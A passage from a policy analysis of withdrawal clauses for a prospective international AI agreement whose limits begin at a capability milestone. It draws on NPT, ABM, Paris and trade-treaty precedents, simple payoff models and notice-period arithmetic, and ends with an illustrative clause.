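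The value of leaving exceeds 3, and the state should leave, if *p* − *q* is greater than 0.65. A rise in the risk of disaster therefore offsets an equal rise in the chance of winning. Once *q* reaches 0.35, even a state that is certain to win does no better by leaving. Two governments with the same lead could decide differently because one of them takes the danger more seriously.

The example so far assumes that the rival stays in the agreement unless this state leaves. Suppose instead that the rival might leave first, and that a state still bound by the limits would then have only a 0.1 chance of winning (*q* = 0.1), which makes being left behind worth −10. If *r* is the chance that the rival leaves, staying is worth 3(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 3 − 13*r*. For a state in an even race, leaving is worth −2, so leaving is better once *r* is above about 0.38. A state that expects a race to leave it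 worse off would therefore still start one if it thought the rival was fairly likely to leave.

Governments would have to guess all of these values. The two sides' true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1, but each government could believe its own chance is 0.8, and both would then leave. The example also assumes the race has a winner. If a lead in AI turned out to be temporary, winning would be worth less than 10 and governments would have less reason to leave.

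### Notice periods against the pace of AI

In the example, the value of notice depended on how much the rival could do with it, which depends on how fast AI is changing. One measure of that pace is the task horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both put its doubling time at about four months.

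If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(m/4) over m months. For a milestone defined as a particular task horizon, the last column of the table shows how far AI would have got by the time a party had to give notice to be free of the agreement on the day the milestone arrived.

| Notice period | Growth in the task horizon during it | Share of the milestone reached when notice must begin |
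|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as in the NPT | About 1.7 times | About 59% |
| 4 months, as Finke proposes | 2 times | 50% |
| 6 months, as in the ABM Treaty | About 2.8 times | About 35% |
| 12 months, as Scher and colleagues propose | 8 times | About 13% |

A system that can do eight hours' worth of skilled work at the start of the period could do about 13 hours' worth after three months and 64 after a year.

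These figures describe unrestricted progress. If the parties keep to their limits during the notice period, their systems should stay near the milestone, and the table shows how far a non-party might get while a party waits for its withdrawal to take effect. The figures also depend heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every eight months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.8 during a year of notice, instead of 8. A system that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and the measurements come mostly from tasks in software and related technical work.

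Even with these reservations, more could change during a notice period under an AI agreement than under the nuclear treaties. The military position between the United States and Russia barely changed in six months of 2002. If AI progress continues at its present rate, both the danger cited by a departing state and the relative positions of the rivals could change a good deal before a six-month notice period expired.

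A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more time, but it also makes a state that is considering leaving decide earlier and with less information. With three months' notice, a government could wait until AI was more than halfway to the milestone. With twelve months' notice, it would have to decide when AI was about an eighth of the way there and the trend could still change. Some governments would hesitate and miss their chance to leave in time, which is good for the agreement, but others would give notice as a precaution.

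### Notice before the milestone arrives

The leading state is the most likely to time its withdrawal notice well, because its developers can measure their own systems before outsiders can, and so see the milestone coming first. This is especially true of milestones based on how much AI research is done by AI, since the evidence is inside the companies.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far its own research is automated. The share of that work that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. If an agreement had set its milestone at AI leading a quarter of a developer's research, Anthropic would have reached it in about six months. To leave by August, a party bound by a six-month notice period would have had to give notice in February, when the index had hardly moved. Only someone with access to the company's internal measurements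 could have seen a reason to do so, and the public did not learn the August figure until September. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so other governments might not have accepted the figure.

A state that gives notice early has no duties to perform before the milestone, because its obligations are still dormant. If it timed its notice right, it could remain a member throughout the notice period, with a vote and a right to information, and leave on the day its duties were due to begin, without ever having been bound by the limits.

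The words "have jeopardized" do not fit a milestone that has not yet been reached, but a government that expects one soon could probably cite a rival's existing programme instead. If its forecast proved wrong, it could revoke its notice of withdrawal, or try to hold it in reserve as North Korea did. If a cautious government would lose nothing by giving notice and later revoking it, it has some reason to give notice whenever the milestone seems close. Its rivals have the same reason, and seeing its notice would give them another.

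But a withdrawal notice is public, so the rest of the world would learn that the leading state expected the milestone within months. Its rivals would speed up, which is why the chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.65 in the worked example. A leader that valued surprise might prefer to give no notice, reach the milestone and conceal it. Helfer asks why any government would leave a treaty openly when it could cheat in private with little risk of discovery. For an AI agreement, part of the answer is that inspections would make cheating harder to hide. Better verification therefore makes the wording of the withdrawal clause more important, because a state that wants to be free of the limits has to rely more on that clause.

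A government may also give notice without intending to leave, and use the notice period to threaten withdrawal. Helfer observes that a state with enough influence can get the other members to revise the terms to keep it. The state closest to the milestone would have the most influence, and might ask for a higher milestone or an exemption for systems it had already built.

### What leaving should cost

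Political scientists have developed a theory of how hard it should be to get out of a treaty, mostly by studying trade agreements. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend a promise without leaving the agreement or breaking it. In the model, two trading countries first bargain over a penalty for using the escape clause, then repeatedly set their trade barriers. In each round, an unexpected change at home may raise the political pressure for protection. A government knows the pressure it faces now but not what either country will face later.

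A country under great pressure can raise its barriers, pay the penalty and return to cooperation in the next round. The other country does not retaliate, partly because it may want to do the same thing one day. The size of the penalty is crucial:

- If escape is free or very cheap, countries use it all the time and the agreement achieves little.
- If it is too expensive, a country hit by a severe shock will abandon the agreement instead.
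- A moderate penalty keeps countries cooperating most of the time and brings them back after a lapse.

Such a clause also makes the agreement easier to reach, because governments worry less about being stuck with a bad bargain.

By this standard, the supreme-interests clause makes leaving very easy. A state that uses it must write a letter and wait, and it pays no compensation. In the worked example, leaving was worth 4 to the state with a clear lead and staying was worth 3, so any penalty above 1 would have kept it in. If its chance of winning were 0.95, leaving would be worth 7, and the penalty would have to be above 4. A penalty set for one lead will be too small for a larger one. If the drafters set it high enough for every case, a state with a large lead might simply break the agreement, which is the other problem in the model.

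The model fits an AI milestone imperfectly. It assumes unexpected domestic shocks that strike each country separately, whereas the milestone is expected and affects everyone at once. Rosendorff and Milner write that shocks common to both countries would not change their central result. A more serious difference is that countries in the model return to the agreement after escaping it. Each accepts the penalty because it wants the other to trust it in later rounds, but a state that leaves an AI agreement to win a race may not think that later rounds matter. The claim that escape without a penalty ruins an agreement therefore applies fairly well to AI, but it is less clear that a moderate penalty would make an AI agreement last.

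The theory has also worked less well in practice than on paper. The main escape clause of the postwar trade system let a country protect an industry against a sudden rise in imports if it compensated its trading partners or accepted retaliation. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but it also summarises research by Pelc, which found that compensation and retaliation became rare over those years. Governments came to rely instead on stated conditions, which a country had to show it met. Others could challenge its claim before the trade system's dispute body, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

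So trade agreements have used two ways to stop abuse, a price and a judge, and the supreme-interests clause has neither.

Helfer writes that the basic worry about escape clauses is that they permit deviation "precisely when treaty compliance is needed most". This tends to happen in trade, because the countries under the most pressure to protect an industry are the ones that do the most damage by protecting it. It would always happen with dormant obligations if the milestone that activated them were also a ground for leaving, because states could then leave just as they first had something to comply with.

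He also reports some evidence that giving reasons can matter. Human rights treaties let a government suspend certain rights in an emergency if it notifies the other parties. The governments most likely to use this power properly, by stating how long the suspension will last and which rights it affects, are stable democracies with strong courts. They seem to be explaining themselves to their own judges and voters more than to other states. A statement of events might similarly restrain a democracy considering leaving an AI agreement, although American courts showed no interest in the statement the United States gave when it left the ABM Treaty. It would probably do less to restrain a government that faces neither independent courts nor competitive elections.

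Data on treaties show that drafters adjust the terms of exit to the problem the treaty addresses. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared notice periods in a sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports that they found the usual period was six or twelve months, and that it tended to be longer where the treaty had an enforcement problem, meaning that members had a strong incentive to break their promises while others kept theirs. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 per cent of the agreements in her book's sample provide for withdrawal, but only 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets states take a temporary break from their obligations.

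An AI agreement would have a severe enforcement problem, so by this pattern it should have a long notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) describes the reasoning for environmental agreements, where long notice is supposed to reduce the temptation to benefit from others' efforts without contributing. But the pattern comes from treaties on subjects that mostly change slowly, and it does not show that long notice worked. In a treaty on fishing or pollution, a year's notice holds a state to its duties for a year. If the obligations are dormant until a milestone arrives, it does so only when the state gives notice after the milestone.

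Scholars disagree about how an easy exit affects what states promise. Helfer argues that states will promise more if they know they can leave, just as people take larger risks when they have insurance. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), a CESifo working paper, finds that in its model the chance that a partner will leave makes it best to cooperate less from the start. The best level of cooperation is always less than full, but high enough that someone would sometimes want to leave. The two views are compatible, since a government may sign more readily because it can leave, yet promise less because its partners can leave too.

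Governments would probably promise a great deal under dormant obligations, because they would not have to do anything yet and each could expect to be able to get out later. But Helfer warns that states that fear a partner's exit invest less in complying, and an AI agreement would need much of that investment before the milestone, in inspectors, chip registers and agreed tests. A government that expected its rival to leave when the duties began would have little reason to pay for these and a good reason to buy more chips.

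## Ways to limit withdrawal, and what they cost

Governments would be more willing to prepare for an AI agreement's limits if they thought their rivals could not easily leave when the limits began. Drafters can make leaving harder by narrowing the permitted grounds, lengthening the process, keeping some duties in force afterward, or limiting the hardware that a departing state still controls. NPT members have argued about most of these measures for more than twenty years and have adopted almost none.

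### Stating what counts as a ground

The simplest remedy is for the treaty to state that reaching the milestone is not an extraordinary event. A notice that cited the milestone would then be defective on its face, and other governments could object without judging whether the departing state was sincere. But that state would probably cite something else that accompanied the milestone, such as a rival's progress, an attempted theft or a new weapon. Drafters could also exclude the burden of the new duties and another party's lawful lead. Each added exclusion would rule out a ground that a state could use as a pretext but that a frightened government might also cite sincerely.

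A closed list of permitted grounds would restrict withdrawal further. The United States wanted one in 1963, and Egypt wanted one in 1966. The CFE Treaty names a specific ground but also keeps the general clause. An AI agreement might allow withdrawal only if another party has broken the limits or a non-party has reached the milestone. The list would achieve little if the departing state could decide for itself whether either had happened.

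Trade law offers a way to divide that judgement between a panel and the government. The main postwar trade agreement lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its security in a war or other international emergency. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel, hearing a complaint by Ukraine against Russia, held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed, but that the government could judge what the emergency required. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical panel find whether an event had happened and leave each party to decide whether the event endangered it.

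The best objection to limiting withdrawal to a list of nuclear events is that drafters cannot foresee every good reason for leaving. Ford imagines a future in which American alliances have collapsed and Poland, South Korea or Taiwan faces an overwhelming threat of invasion. Few drafters would have put the collapse of an alliance on such a list, yet Ford thinks it would be wrong to tell a country in that position to give up its existence for the sake of the NPT. He also cites the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 left open whether even using nuclear weapons might be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. Ford reads the opinion as saying that such use would be lawful, which goes further than the Court did.

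### Longer notice that nobody can save up

A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more time, but a state can still wait out the whole period while its duties are dormant. Drafters could prevent this by delaying the withdrawal a further twelve months if the milestone arrives during the notice period. A state could then avoid the limits only by giving notice more than a year ahead, with much less evidence of when the milestone would arrive.

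A companion rule would treat a suspended notice as revoked, and make a party that revoked its notice restart the full notice period if it later chose to withdraw. North Korea could not then have claimed in 2003 that only one day remained of the notice it suspended in 1993. But the rule could discourage such suspensions, and the one in 1993 let two governments back away from a crisis without either conceding much. A state eleven months into a twelve-month notice would lose all that time by revoking it, and might prefer to let the notice run. The treaty could keep some flexibility by letting the parties extend a notice period if they all agreed.

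The main difficulty is Finke's case of a non-party that is catching up, because a long notice period would hold back the treaty's members and not the non-party. Drafters could set a shorter period for that case, but someone would then have to establish that the non-party was close to catching up.

### Barring exit for a time

The Paris Agreement on climate change bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. It could not give notice until 4 November 2019, and it left exactly a year later, the day after a presidential election. The next administration rejoined within months. These rules kept the country in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term. The three-year bar had expired by January 2025, so it did not delay the second withdrawal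 that Trump ordered that month.

A party can also get around the Paris bar by leaving the parent climate convention of 1992, which automatically takes it out of the Paris Agreement. The convention's own three-year bar had expired long before 2017, but Trump did not use this route in his first term. The drafters of an AI agreement attached to a broader treaty would need to check for a similar route.

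A three-year bar on withdrawal that starts when an agreement enters into force would suit a milestone badly. Nobody knows when the milestone will arrive, so the bar could end a month before it. Drafters could instead tie the bar to the event, as the nuclear prohibition treaty does when it keeps a state bound until an armed conflict is over. For example, the agreement could prevent any withdrawal from taking effect during the two years after the milestone. Governments have found ways around a bar of this kind in the landmine convention. Five states left before any war reached them, and Ukraine, which was already at war, suspended the convention. A bar on withdrawal therefore has to cover suspension as well.

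In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* (2005), Bunn and Rhinelander mention a voluntary version in which as many parties as possible would renounce the right to leave until the next review conference. A government that means to stay gives up little by making such a promise. If a leading AI power made the promise every year and then declined to renew it, its rivals would be warned well before any formal notice of withdrawal. The power could avoid giving that warning by refusing on principle, from the beginning, to make the promise.

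The objection to any bar on withdrawal is that it binds members while countries outside the treaty move ahead. American negotiators in 1963 wanted a withdrawal clause because of China, and would very probably have rejected a bar that made no exception for tests by a country outside the treaty.

### Review by the Security Council or the other parties

Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the NPT already allows others to restrain a withdrawal. Its drafters added to the 1963 clause a requirement to notify the Security Council and state the reasons for leaving. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude from this that the parties in effect asked the Council to "police withdrawals". They think the Council can prohibit or delay an exit, or make the departing state give up equipment first.

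The negotiating record supports a weaker reading, because having to inform the Council does not mean needing its permission. Joyner reads the same article as a right to withdraw unilaterally.

The argument produced some practical proposals. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that a withdrawal notice should prompt an "automatic review" by the Security Council. A UN panel of former ministers and presidents wanted a notice to trigger immediate verification of the departing state's compliance. Bunn and Rhinelander proposed that the Council announce its policy before the next case arose. As a precedent, they cited Resolution 1540, a general measure adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

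The veto is a worse problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Security Council can at least act against a small state that has no protector among the permanent members. But the two countries whose departure from an AI agreement would matter most, the United States and China, are both permanent members. Each could veto any enforcement order against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement.

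An AI agreement would therefore need its own meeting of the parties, where the departing state had no vote. The CFE Treaty required a conference, and Russia told the others there that their appeals were useless. A meeting could still send inspectors while the departing state had to admit them, and establish who had reached the milestone. It could also decide whether the remaining members would keep to the limits, which might stop one departure from ending the agreement by default. But if the agreement had only two important members, one rival would in effect be judging the other.

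### Duties that outlast membership

Other proposals accept that a state may leave but keep some of its duties alive. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, set out the most complete version in January 2020. According to Ford, he thought it impossible to deny the right to withdraw but possible to discourage its use. He wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution, before any particular case arose, that would do the following:

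- give the IAEA wider powers of inspection in any state that it found in breach of its safeguards agreement
- keep the most sensitive plants in a departing state under "irreversible" safeguards
- forbid a former member to make weapons with material or facilities that had been under safeguards
- define any announcement of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, which would prepare the way for binding measures once the exit took effect.

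He also offered a narrower alternative that would treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

Irreversible safeguards would rely on an older type of inspection agreement, which covers particular plants and materials whether or not the country belongs to the NPT. The comprehensive agreements that NPT members sign, such as North Korea's, end when the country leaves the treaty. Goldschmidt wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, to require an agreement of the older type before any nuclear transfer.

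Several governments had proposed parts of this earlier. France argued in 2004 that a departing state should return the nuclear materials, equipment and technology it had acquired from others as a member. Germany wanted all such equipment, and even "know-how", to stay under safeguards and in peaceful use permanently. In 2005 Sally Horn, an American official, defended the return of equipment, pointing out that removing materials from a state that broke its safeguards agreement was not a new idea, as the Carnegie Endowment reported. In 2008 the United States and South Korea called on all countries to end nuclear cooperation with any state that left.

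The Security Council took up two of these ideas in Resolution 1887 of September 2009. It encouraged suppliers to secure the return of their exports if the recipient left the NPT, and urged them to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. Ford calls the resolution non-binding.

A state's liability for earlier breaches is the least controversial of the duties that survive withdrawal. A statement on Article X published by Scoop reaffirms this liability. It requires no change to the NPT, but it does little to prevent a state from leaving with what it has built.

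In an AI agreement, governments could write these terms into the deals under which they supply chips. The buyer would agree to return the chips if it left, and to admit inspectors until it had done so. This might work well for countries that import their chips, but it would do little to constrain the United States, whose companies design many of them, or China to the extent that it makes its own. The nuclear proposals had the same weakness. Bunn and Rhinelander admit that it is unclear what North Korea would have had to give up, since it had copied a published reactor design and probably used its own uranium. AI adds a further difficulty, because a state that returned every chip could still keep copies of the models it had trained on them.

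Ford accepts one objection to applying such rules to the NPT, which is that countries joined a treaty with an exit clause and it is unfair to change those terms later. This objection would not apply to a new agreement that included the duties from the start. Competition between suppliers might be harder to overcome. Ford reports that only the United States and Japan refused nuclear supplies to countries without an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. A chip exporter that insisted on strict terms could similarly lose customers to one that did not.

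### What the NPT conferences did

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2003 preparatory meeting mostly avoided the subject of withdrawal, and the 2004 meeting reached no consensus on the French and German proposals. The 2005 review conference agreed on no substantive text. The 2010 conference agreed on a final document but adopted none of the proposed restrictions. Nearly three decades after North Korea's first notice, Ford could find no action on such proposals except Resolution 1887.

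One reason he gives is that Iran wanted to keep its own exit easy, an interest he thinks Saudi Arabia and Turkey shared. He also believes Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States and its allies. This is a former American official's inference about their motives, although China did keep the Security Council from acting on North Korea's withdrawal.

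The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected on principle to making withdrawal harder. Many of its members think the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that everyone else has given up, and that restricting withdrawal would lock the others into that arrangement while the five delayed disarmament. Supporters of the proposals often replied that they wanted to deter only states that had violated the treaty, but this persuaded few members.

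Ford calls the movement's position flawed, partly because countries without nuclear weapons also benefit when their neighbours do not get them. Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, argue that states may legitimately use withdrawal to press for disarmament, because their complaints inside the treaty have produced so little. The threat of a mass departure is among the few forms of pressure these countries have, whether or not leaving would produce disarmament. A state that is behind in AI might value the right to leave an AI agreement for the same reason, if the agreement's limits preserved a rival's lead.

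States continued to discuss withdrawal. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper from the group's eleven members, included discouraging withdrawal among its topics. At the 2026 review conference, the first draft of the outcome document had two paragraphs on withdrawal. According to an automatic transcript of one meeting, published by the United Nations (2026), Canada wanted to keep the paragraphs, Japan welcomed their wording on responsibility for violations committed before a withdrawal, and Cameroon, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, supported them as drafted. No speaker at that meeting objected to them.

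That was a much smaller step than the proposals of 2004, since it did not change the right to withdraw. It still failed, because of an unrelated dispute. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In the final round the drafters also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme, apparently because Russia objected. On 22 May the conference's president announced that there was no consensus. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031.

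The NPT parties had to make any new rule by consensus, and they already had a right to leave that was easy to use. States negotiating an AI agreement could settle the exit terms before any of them had such a right to defend.

### Making departure physically slow

A limit on what a state holds can work even if the state ignores every rule about withdrawal. The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement could cap the number of advanced chips in each country or place large clusters under joint control, as some of the drafts would. A state that left when the milestone arrived would then have to acquire and install hardware before it could benefit from leaving.

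Unlike a duty to surrender chips on departure, this does not depend on the cooperation of a state that has already decided to leave. But governments would have to accept the controls years before the milestone, and dormant obligations appeal to them largely because such obligations demand little at first. Governments might also fear that a rival could misuse a shared switch in a crisis. A cap would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation.

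### No clause, or a fixed term

Drafters could leave out the withdrawal clause and rely on the Vienna Convention's presumption against withdrawal, but they would lose the notice period and the statement of events. A state determined to leave would either break the agreement or argue that the parties had always meant to allow withdrawal. A leader would also have trouble persuading a legislature to ratify an agreement with no lawful way out, as Harriman said of the Senate in 1963.

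A fixed term lets a government that dislikes the agreement wait for it to expire instead of claiming an emergency. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, but neither party ever withdrew from the treaty. But a term chosen in advance could end just as AI approached the milestone. A better term would start at the milestone and run for perhaps five years, with renewal by agreement. The state leading in AI would still have the most bargaining power at each renewal, and could demand looser limits in return for staying.

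### Fewer members, or more secret breaches

All these remedies face the objection that governments will refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave, or will join and cheat. The trade model of escape clauses supports both claims, because in that model an exit that is too burdensome makes an agreement harder to reach and leads a government under severe pressure to break its promises.

The evidence from treaties is less clear. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement despite its three-year bar on withdrawal, but each sets its own climate target, so joining committed them to rather little. The NPT, which is easy to leave, has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). No treaty with demanding limits and a strict exit has been open to the same countries, so there is nothing to compare the NPT with. An easy exit does not prevent cheating, since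 North Korea did secret nuclear work before each announcement that it was withdrawing.

Strict withdrawal terms can also lead members to stay without cooperating. Pretorius and Sauer draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave or complain. Later scholars found that members may turn to passive resistance when leaving is too hard and nobody listens to their complaints. In an AI agreement, such a member might delay its reports, underpay the inspectors and dispute every measurement that brought the milestone closer.

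Whether a government accepts a strict exit may depend on when others ask it to. The invented numbers from the earlier worked example can show why. Let *a* be the chance that a state will have a clear lead at the milestone, and *b* the chance that its rival will. If exit is free, a leader leaves and gets 4. The trailing state then has a 0.2 chance of winning the race, which is worth −8 to it. If neither leads, both stay and get 3. Before anyone knows the outcome, free exit is worth:

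4*a* − 8*b* + 3(1 − *a* − *b*) = 3 + *a* − 11*b*

A bar that nobody could evade would keep both states in the agreement and be worth 3. On these numbers, a state should prefer free exit only if it is more than eleven times as likely to lead as to trail. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of trailing would narrowly favour the bar if it gave itself a 50 per cent chance of leading, but would oppose it at 60 per cent.

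The calculation suggests that drafters should settle the exit terms early, while the likely leader is still not sure it will lead. This assumes that barring withdrawal keeps both sides within the limits. If the rival could break them in secret, an honest state would be worse off if it could not leave, so strict exit terms are only worth having with good inspections.

Giving members less reason to leave may also limit withdrawal. Ford argues that American security guarantees have long helped remove allies' need to build nuclear weapons, and he wants the United States to strengthen those guarantees as well as deter withdrawal. An AI agreement might do something similar by giving states that are behind in AI a share of the benefits from the most advanced permitted systems.

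### Force against a state that has left

A state that has lawfully withdrawn from an AI agreement does not breach it by training a system that the agreement forbids. Under international law, other governments could attack that state only with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the Council could order force to stop a former NPT member from doing what the treaty had prohibited, because the Council's power does not depend on whether the state is still a party. The same reasoning would apply to AI, but any permanent member of the Council could veto the use of force.

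Self-defence would not easily justify a strike on a training run. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is neither, even if it might end in disaster. A government that believed the new system could kill everyone would argue that it made no sense to wait. Most other governments would probably still regard the strike as illegal, and the state under attack would claim a right to fight back.

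Ford suggests that American allies agree beforehand that a hostile country's withdrawal from the NPT threatens them collectively, and that it could justify invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty. But Article 5 also requires an armed attack, so a withdrawal could justify consultations among the allies but hardly a war.

The United States came close to using force against North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander recount that after the Council failed to act effectively in 1993, the American defence secretary concluded that force was necessary to stop the country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Negotiations began before anyone ordered an attack. North Korea may already have had enough material for one or two nuclear weapons, while the states most likely to leave an AI agreement at the milestone have hundreds or thousands of them. One of those states might not be able to tell a raid on its data centres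 from the start of a larger war.

The threat of force would also weaken the notice system. If giving notice makes a country a target, a government that wants to leave has a strong reason to say nothing and to hide or disperse its chips. The other members would then lose the warning that the notice period is meant to provide.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines several of the remedies for an agreement with a milestone. It is illustrative only, and no government has proposed it.

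1. A party may withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events connected with the agreement's subject have already put its supreme interests in danger. It must give the other parties twelve months' notice and a statement of the events.
2. A party may not rely on the arrival of the milestone in any party's systems, on the duties that then begin, or on another party's lawful lead.
3. If the milestone arrives during the notice period, the withdrawal takes effect twelve months after that arrival.
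4. The notice period is three months, and paragraphs 2 and 3 do not apply, if the technical panel finds that another party has broken the limits, or that a non-party has reached the milestone without help from the party giving notice. The panel must decide within 30 days of the notice, and members from the states concerned may not vote.
5. A party that revokes or suspends its notice must start again with a new one. A party may suspend its duties only if the panel has found that another party broke the limits.
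6. For five years after leaving, a former party must admit inspectors to the chip clusters it declared as a member. It remains liable for earlier breaches.

Suppose a party's own developers reach the milestone in March, and the government, expecting this, gave notice the previous June. Under a copy of the NPT's clause, its withdrawal would have taken effect by September, before any duty began. Here it stays bound until the following March. It cannot cite its own success as grounds for withdrawal, but it can cite something else, because paragraph 1 still leaves the decision to the party. The clause delays such a state by a year and, if the state honours paragraph 6, gives the other parties inspections after that, but it does not stop a state that is willing to break the agreement.

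The clause is harshest on a party whose rival reaches the milestone lawfully. The trailing state may sincerely feel threatened, but paragraph 2 excludes that reason, so it cannot withdraw in three months. A state that could end up in this position would probably refuse to sign unless the treaty also required the leader to place its new system under inspection and stop improving it. If the leader then continued past the limits, the panel could find a breach and the trailing state could leave in three months.

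If a non-party reaches the milestone, members can also leave in three months, which is a little faster than Finke proposed. The wording about help is meant to stop a government from passing its technology to a friendly outsider and then citing the outsider's success. The main weakness is that the panel may not be able to find out what happened. China's first nuclear test left fallout that other countries could detect, but an outsider can train an AI system in private and has no duty to admit inspectors. If the panel could not decide, the twelve-month period would apply, and a member with good reason to leave might have to wait while the outsider advanced. Reversing that default would let any party leave quickly by alleging a secret foreign project. The twelve-month default seems safer while inspectors can account for most of the world's advanced chips, because an outsider would then have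 few to train on. If inspectors could not account for many of the chips, a three-month default would be easier to defend.
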